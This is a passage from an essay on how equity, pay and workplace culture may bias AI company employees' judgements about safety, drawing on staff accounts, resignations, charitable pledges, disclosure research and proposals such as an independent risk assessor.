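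The staff may also be right. If their forecast proves accurate in 2030, that would show they had good reason for their optimism about AI's abilities, but not that each of them had reached it independently. The question is also about what AI will be able to do, so we can learn little about their safety views from the answer. Someone who expects AI to win a Nobel prize may find the prospect wonderful or terrifying.

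### Alarmed about AI, loyal to the company

Many AI company employees are no calmer than outsiders about the models they build, so company culture does not simply reassure people. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) reports that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates spoke to Axios. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others say that training should stop.

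Nobody outside the company knows how many employees "many" means. But Anthropic's shares had begun trading only five days earlier, so any sources who owned shares were spreading news that could cost them money. They weren't convinced that all was well, despite their equity and the company's culture.

Some employees have also spoken under their own names. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and said AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science work at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

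A culture that encourages alarm about AI while protecting trust in the employer would explain these cases better than one that hides danger. Alarm has been part of Anthropic's culture from early on. In a 2022 memo to staff, Amodei put the chance that human-level AI would destroy or permanently stunt humanity at 20 to 30 percent. According to Zarkesh, this fear even supports loyalty to the company, because the more dangerous AI is, the more it matters that the right people build it.

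People outside Anthropic can start with the same fear and reach the opposite view of the company. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters demanded a ban on AI that builds more powerful AI, and Coxon spoke to them. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company was trying to show that a business can build AI carefully and succeed commercially.

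An Anthropic employee who warns that AI is dangerous is repeating what the chief executive has told staff for years, so the warning is weaker evidence of independent thinking than it appears. An employee who says Anthropic should stop training is disagreeing with the company's strategy and probably acting against their financial interest. That opinion deserves more attention, and at least some of the insiders in the Axios report seem to hold it.

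Rapid growth may be weakening Anthropic's old culture. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it has at times struggled to keep its focus on safety. A recruit who joins a sales team in 2026 may absorb quite different beliefs from those Vendrov encountered over lunch.

### What employees can say in public

A former OpenAI employee described the company's review process to Transformer as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look, and few addressed whether it was right. A former OpenAI researcher said that claims about how good AI will be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides.

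The employee said that this affected which projects people took on, since nobody wants to spend months on a paper they may never be able to publish. When a researcher avoids a project for this reason, the experiment is never run. The public then misses the result as well as the researcher's opinion, and even colleagues inside the company don't see the result.

Nanda described similar limits on media appearances in an online exchange about whether safety researchers should publicly call for a halt to the AI race. He expects large companies to allow interviews only by employees they trust not to produce damaging headlines, and said communications departments often require the right to edit a podcast. An employee who said something too inflammatory would probably lose permission to do more interviews. Someone who kept going on prominent podcasts against instructions and embarrassed the company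 might be fired.

He tries to say only true things and avoids subjects on which he can't say anything worthwhile. He admitted that people may draw some wrong conclusions from his 80,000 Hours interview if they assume he was speaking his mind fully. That applies to his remarks about his colleagues and the good that safety teams do. Those remarks are probably sincere, but a listener can't know what he left out.

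Nanda considers these rules normal for a large company and sees no sign in them that its safety decisions are bad. He is more worried that public criticism would lead senior figures to see safety researchers as radical troublemakers and stop listening to them. A writer whose book calls for a global ban on superintelligent AI disagreed. The writer argued that if researchers can keep their jobs and give interviews only by never saying that the world should stop, their cheerful technical talks mislead the public about how bad the situation is.

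Silence can also mislead colleagues. The former OpenAI and DeepMind employee who described the miasma of fear thinks very few people act on their own beliefs about what is safe to say, and that almost everyone watches everyone else. Asch found that people went along with the group far less often when just one other person gave the right answer. The book's author hoped for a similar effect at AI companies, and guessed that a dozen respected employees who openly favoured a halt could make it easier for their colleagues to say the same.

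Nanda doubted that more than 50 employees at any company, out of thousands, would sign such a statement. He agreed that trying to change opinion inside a company was worthwhile, but thought an internal memo or comments in company-wide channels, which outsiders would not see, would work better and carry less risk.

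## What employees can do about it, and the case for not joining

Nanda, who warned impressionable people away from some companies, told 80,000 Hours that he can hold on to a dissenting view with "active effort". He was more specific about research, saying that a good researcher looks back over the past few weeks, picks out the hypotheses they have grown attached to, and tries to find flaws in them. He meant this as a way to do better science, but an employee could use the same method to test their belief that their company is handling a danger well.

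In the online exchange about speaking publicly, Nanda added that someone very worried about AI should join such a company only if they think joining will, on balance, reduce the risk. This is a sensible test for a candidate, but when an employee repeats it after two years, the job may have changed the judgement they rely on.

### Selling or refusing the shares

Selling shares reduces the financial incentive but not the social ones. The hypothetical employee who stood to lose $400,000 from a delay would lose only $80,000 if they had already sold $4 million of their $5 million in shares. However, they would pay tax on the sale and give up any later gains on those shares. They would also need permission to sell, and might not get it until after the difficult decision.

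An Anthropic employee commenting on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* believed that many colleagues had used the proceeds of earlier share sales to exercise more of their stock options. For tax reasons, this could greatly increase what they could later donate if the shares kept rising, but it also left them with less cash in reserve if the shares fell.

Refusing equity removes the stake altogether, but it can be very expensive. Another commenter put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000, and equity makes up a large part of the total. Carlsmith worried about expecting only safety staff to refuse it. He thought that many strong researchers care about both safety and money, and that some would choose to work on making models more capable if that paid much better. A company could avoid this by paying safety staff the same total in cash, though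 those employees would still have a salary to protect.

Carlsmith plans to accept the equity for now and reconsider later, but he has pointed out that he has a conflict of interest even before any shares vest, because he will get them if he stays.

Bailey made a broader commitment to donate everything a job at an AI company would pay, in salary or shares, beyond what a less lucrative job would. Bailey told several close friends or relatives about the commitment and invited anyone to ask, even in front of other people, whether Bailey was keeping it. One reader suggested that the job may have lost its appeal because giving money away feels like losing it. If so, the commitment could make someone unfairly reluctant to take a job they ought to take.

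### Pledging shares to charity

The Anthropic employee in Carlsmith's thread had made their own pledge legally binding. According to this employee, the company matches donations from relatively early staff three to one, on up to half of their equity, and donations from later staff one to one, on up to a quarter. An early employee with $4 million in shares could therefore pledge $2 million, and charity would receive $8 million. A later employee with the same holding could pledge $1 million, and charity would receive $2 million.

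A pledge weakens the personal motive, since the donor can no longer spend the money, but donors usually care about the charities they choose. If the match rises and falls with the share price, the early employee now has $2 million of their own and $8 million for charity depending on Anthropic's success, compared with $4 million before the pledge. An 8% fall in the price would cost the charities $640,000. An employee who values money for the charities as much as money for themselves therefore has a bigger stake after the pledge.

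The tie to the company lasts until someone sells the shares, so a donor who wants to weaken it can give early and let the charity sell immediately. The matching scheme doesn't require anyone to wait, but the hope of a higher share price encourages waiting. One commenter objected that there was no point in being a rich philanthropist if the world ended before the money was spent.

Carlsmith guessed that many people in effective altruism should be glad, on balance, that various Anthropic employees kept their equity, depending on how much those employees give and to whom. He may be right about the good the money will do, but the donors could still be biased when they judge the company's models.

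### Being unbiased and being believed

Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have owned any of its shares. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in Axios' *Scoop*. By then, his post announcing the resignation had more than 115 million views. Most earlier critics who resigned from AI companies, particularly Google, had worked there for years and presumably kept their shares when they left.

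Coxon still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. His main warning was about the whole industry, and if governments had responded by restricting it, those shares would have lost value too. Criticism aimed only at Anthropic might have helped OpenAI. But he told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, though he feared it would under pressure.

Giving up the shares made Coxon easier to believe, but it doesn't show whether his assessment was right, or whether the shares would have changed his mind if he had stayed.

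The Anthropic employee in Carlsmith's thread drew the same distinction. They had thought fairly seriously about irrevocably donating all their equity or never taking possession of it. They didn't expect this to improve their judgement much, but thought it might be useful to have one employee who was visibly free of this bias "when things got crazy". Someone replied that owning shares can also make a person more credible, because a shareholder who calls for caution is arguing against their own interest. Another participant thought this would work only inside the company, where the speaker could tell colleagues that they all stood to lose. The public often assumes that talk of extinction is good for business, so someone speaking to the public is more credible without shares.

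Some people can't appear independent, whatever they do. Wiblin notes that people wouldn't have seen Karnofsky as independent no matter where he worked, because he is married to Anthropic's president.

### Friends outside and conditions for leaving

80,000 Hours advises people who take these jobs to keep friends outside the company and to avoid talking only to people whose income depends on its success. It also suggests that researchers spend some of their working time with an outside safety group if they can. These steps address the social source of bias, because the employee keeps hearing objections from people who believe them. Outside friends may also notice things that colleagues miss, as Vendrov's friend did when Vendrov was unhappy at Anthropic.

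Confidentiality is the main obstacle to checking one's views with friends outside the company. An employee can't show a friend the test results that changed their mind, so the friend must either take the employee's word or discount it. In *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), safety researchers asked about their movement's mistakes often mentioned insularity and a lack of independent thought. An employee whose outside friends all work in AI safety is therefore consulting another group with a shared outlook. An economist or a nurse would know less about the subject but would have no position in the field to defend.

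A reader of *Selling out to AI companies is bad*, by the campaigner Holly Elmore, asked whether other precautions might help people who join anyway. Employees could live well below their salary and save the rest, so that they never need the job to maintain their standard of living. They could announce "yellow lines", at which they would seriously consider leaving, and "red lines", at which they would leave. They could also plan in advance how to check, as objectively as possible, whether the company was changing them. The reader was open to the answer that none of this works.

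Before joining, a researcher could write down that they will reconsider staying if the company moves them from safety work to product work, and will resign if it releases a model over its safety team's written objection. Each condition describes an event, so the researcher can't easily talk themselves out of noticing it. Such a list is most useful against gradual change of the kind Zarkesh described at Anthropic, where no single step seems worth resigning over.

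The most important conditions are harder to write. Karnofsky told Wiblin that he could not name a test result at which he would stop developing AI. He would want no part in a system that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, and he would see no good reason to pause if the case for the system's safety were strong enough. Between those cases, his decision would depend on what a pause could achieve. An employee with a similar view could write a condition such as "leave if a pause would help", but would have to judge whether it had been met while working for a company that would lose money from a pause.

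Carlsmith usefully recorded his beliefs before he started. He wrote that the technology that companies like Anthropic are building has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, that nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that Anthropic might one day need to drop out of the race. If he gives a much lower figure in 2028, he and his readers can ask why. He might have changed his mind because of good evidence he couldn't have seen in 2025. A regular review can show that someone's views have changed, but it can't by itself show whether they learned something or just drifted. It would probably work better if the employee also had to list the best arguments against their present view, since a similar exercise sharply reduced deadlock in Babcock and Loewenstein's experiments.

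Leaving also has a downside, because the company loses someone who might have objected next time. In *paulb's quick takes*, a commenter preferred that employees stay, protest against harmful work and refuse to do it. The person who replied agreed, but counted anything that helps a leading company build more capable models as harmful, including cleaning its floors. Anyone who adopts this approach needs a narrower definition of harmful work, and would be wise to settle on it before starting the job.

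### Telling people about the conflict

Carlsmith and Karnofsky both disclosed their financial interests. Disclosure is easy and helps the audience account for a speaker's bias, but it doesn't change that bias.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, tested the effects of disclosing a conflict of interest. Participants guessed the value of the coins in a jar that they saw briefly and from a distance. Advisers who could examine the jar closely gave them a suggested figure. When the advisers earned more for accurate guesses, they suggested about $16 on average. When they earned more for high guesses and the guessers didn't know it, they suggested about $20. When the guessers knew about that incentive, the advisers suggested about $24.

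The guessers allowed for some of the exaggeration but not enough, and they earned less than guessers who didn't know about the conflict. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore suggested that the advice got worse because advisers may have felt entitled to exaggerate once the guessers had been warned, and may have raised their figures because they expected the guessers to discount them.

A safety researcher who discloses their shares has a reputation to protect and usually tries to tell the truth, so disclosure may not make their advice worse. But a reader who learns that a researcher owns $5 million in shares still doesn't know how far to adjust the researcher's estimate of the danger. Disclosure adds very little within the company, since nearly everyone in a meeting owns shares too.

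### An assessor without equity

*Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* puts the responsibility on companies, which set the terms of employment. Anthropic could take the idea further by having its Long-Term Benefit Trust employ a risk assessor. The assessor would own no shares, see the same test results as the company's safety staff, and report to the trustees before a release. Managers who own shares would have no say over the assessor's pay or promotion.

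Using an assessor Anthropic doesn't control would reduce social bias as well as financial bias, because the assessor's career would not depend on colleagues. The salary would be trivial for Anthropic. The bigger drawback would be giving an outsider access to its most closely guarded results, possibly while delaying a launch.

The assessor would still need employees to explain the results, and could not easily discover which tests nobody had run. After a year of working alongside those employees, the assessor might be friends with them. The assessor might also come to feel that a report with no warnings makes their job look unnecessary, which would bias them toward giving warnings. Even a firm report might not be enough, since founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

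### Why some critics say to stay away

Elmore argues that influence flows from the company to the employee, which implies that all these measures come too late. The reader who asked about red lines thought this argument rested on two plausible ideas, that people underestimate how much money, power and prestige affect their judgement and that they overestimate how much they influence others. The reader added that everyone's net influence must sum to zero, because any influence one person exerts is influence another person receives.

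If that is right, and a chief executive addresses thousands of people every two weeks, most of them must be influenced more than they influence others. Some of what they hear will be true, so their beliefs won't necessarily get worse. A few advisers could still have a large effect, as Nanda hopes. Another reader called Elmore's advice overstated and probably harmful if taken literally, and complained that it pushed people towards a conclusion without giving them much information to reach their own.

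Another critic, who always tells software engineers not to work at these companies, thinks institutional pressure there can distort everything employees think, do and say. The critic's crucial test is whether people can notice that their safety work is failing and then stop. The critic believes every major company fails this test and anyone who joins one probably will too. Even those who plan to raise the alarm may wait too long, because they can do it only once and the evidence of danger builds up without an obvious turning point.

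Coxon, Kokotajlo and Zarkesh all worked at these companies and still concluded that something was badly wrong, so the pressure doesn't overcome everyone. But we wouldn't hear from an employee whose judgement had failed in the way the critic describes, because they would have no reason to write a resignation letter.

One reply to the critic was that the stakes are so high that even a tiny improvement matters. If these companies have even a 20% chance of building a safe superintelligence, someone who raised it to 20.01% by joining would have done an enormous amount of good. That is true, but someone with distorted judgement could just as easily lower it to 19.99%. So the higher the stakes, the more it matters whether the critic is right about how the job affects people's judgement.

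In *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt Ellen argues that working long hours at a for-profit company, surrounded by people with the same kind of pay, makes it hard to think clearly about safety. An employee who sold all their shares would still have the same hours and colleagues. In a related exchange about whether safety research at big companies is merely ceremonial, someone replied that this was far from obvious, and that it is good for some safety researchers to know what is going on inside those companies.

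*Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* raises a problem that employees can't solve individually. Bankruptcy and the end of the world are equally bad for a company's finances, so a company that followed its financial interests would accept a significant risk of human extinction in exchange for more revenue. It could do so even if nearly all its employees would prefer otherwise, for example by hiring people whose honest beliefs suit it. Even if joining the company didn't affect these employees' judgement, they could still be the wrong people to rely on.

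Carlsmith agreed with much of what the critics say about the danger. He thought no private company should be able to impose this much risk on everyone, and he supported the right kind of global ban on superintelligence until people understand far better how to build it safely. He was joining Anthropic to work on Claude's character, and he could think that work worth doing without believing that the company had the problem under control. One reader felt that the bolded passages in his post gave a very different picture from the rest of it.

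Karnofsky argues more confidently that for many people, a company like Anthropic will be the best place to steer AI in a good direction. He told Wiblin of 39 projects he would like people to take on, and the amount of useful work to be done was one reason he joined Anthropic. If he is right, many people who stay away will do less good elsewhere. But his argument is about how much a clear-headed person could do there, and the critics doubt that people who join stay clear-headed.

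One of Bailey's fears about joining Google DeepMind was wrongly coming to believe that alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, isn't very hard. Bailey also thought that safety work at a company is worth more if alignment is easier. An employee who became more optimistic about alignment would therefore see their own job as more valuable, and have less reason to question that optimism. At the time, Bailey expected to join Australia's new government AI safety institute instead.

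### Biases outside the companies

People who turn these jobs down give up some access to the most capable models, or at least believe they do. The researcher David Krueger told Transformer that for some people, work without that access feels less relevant. Those who decline also face other pressures. A researcher at a non-profit needs grants, and if Anthropic's employees keep their pledges to donate, a growing share of those grants may come from people who own the company's stock.

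Money from AI safety funders can also bias people. After Kokotajlo left OpenAI without signing its agreement, a participant in *simeon c's shortform* suggested that these funders reward him, partly to encourage others to do the same. Such payments would make it easier for people to speak freely, but if funders paid only those who went on to criticise their employer, they would also give employees a financial reason to reach critical conclusions.

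Outside groups can have the same problem with secrecy as AI companies. In another discussion, someone recalled agreeing at 23 to work on a secret project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about AI. They knew then that this was risky for their judgement, but thought the risk was reasonable. The institute also knew of the danger and made some effort to reduce it. The same person thought that people in AI safety often hold strong but somewhat arbitrary views about what would be very bad to do. They also thought it had sometimes been good that Anthropic's staff put little pressure on its leaders.

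Critics also have reputations to protect. A critic who has spent years telling engineers that these jobs will corrupt them would be embarrassed to meet an engineer who had worked at Anthropic for a decade and still judged its models fairly. The critic would be tempted to conclude that the engineer had been corrupted without noticing.
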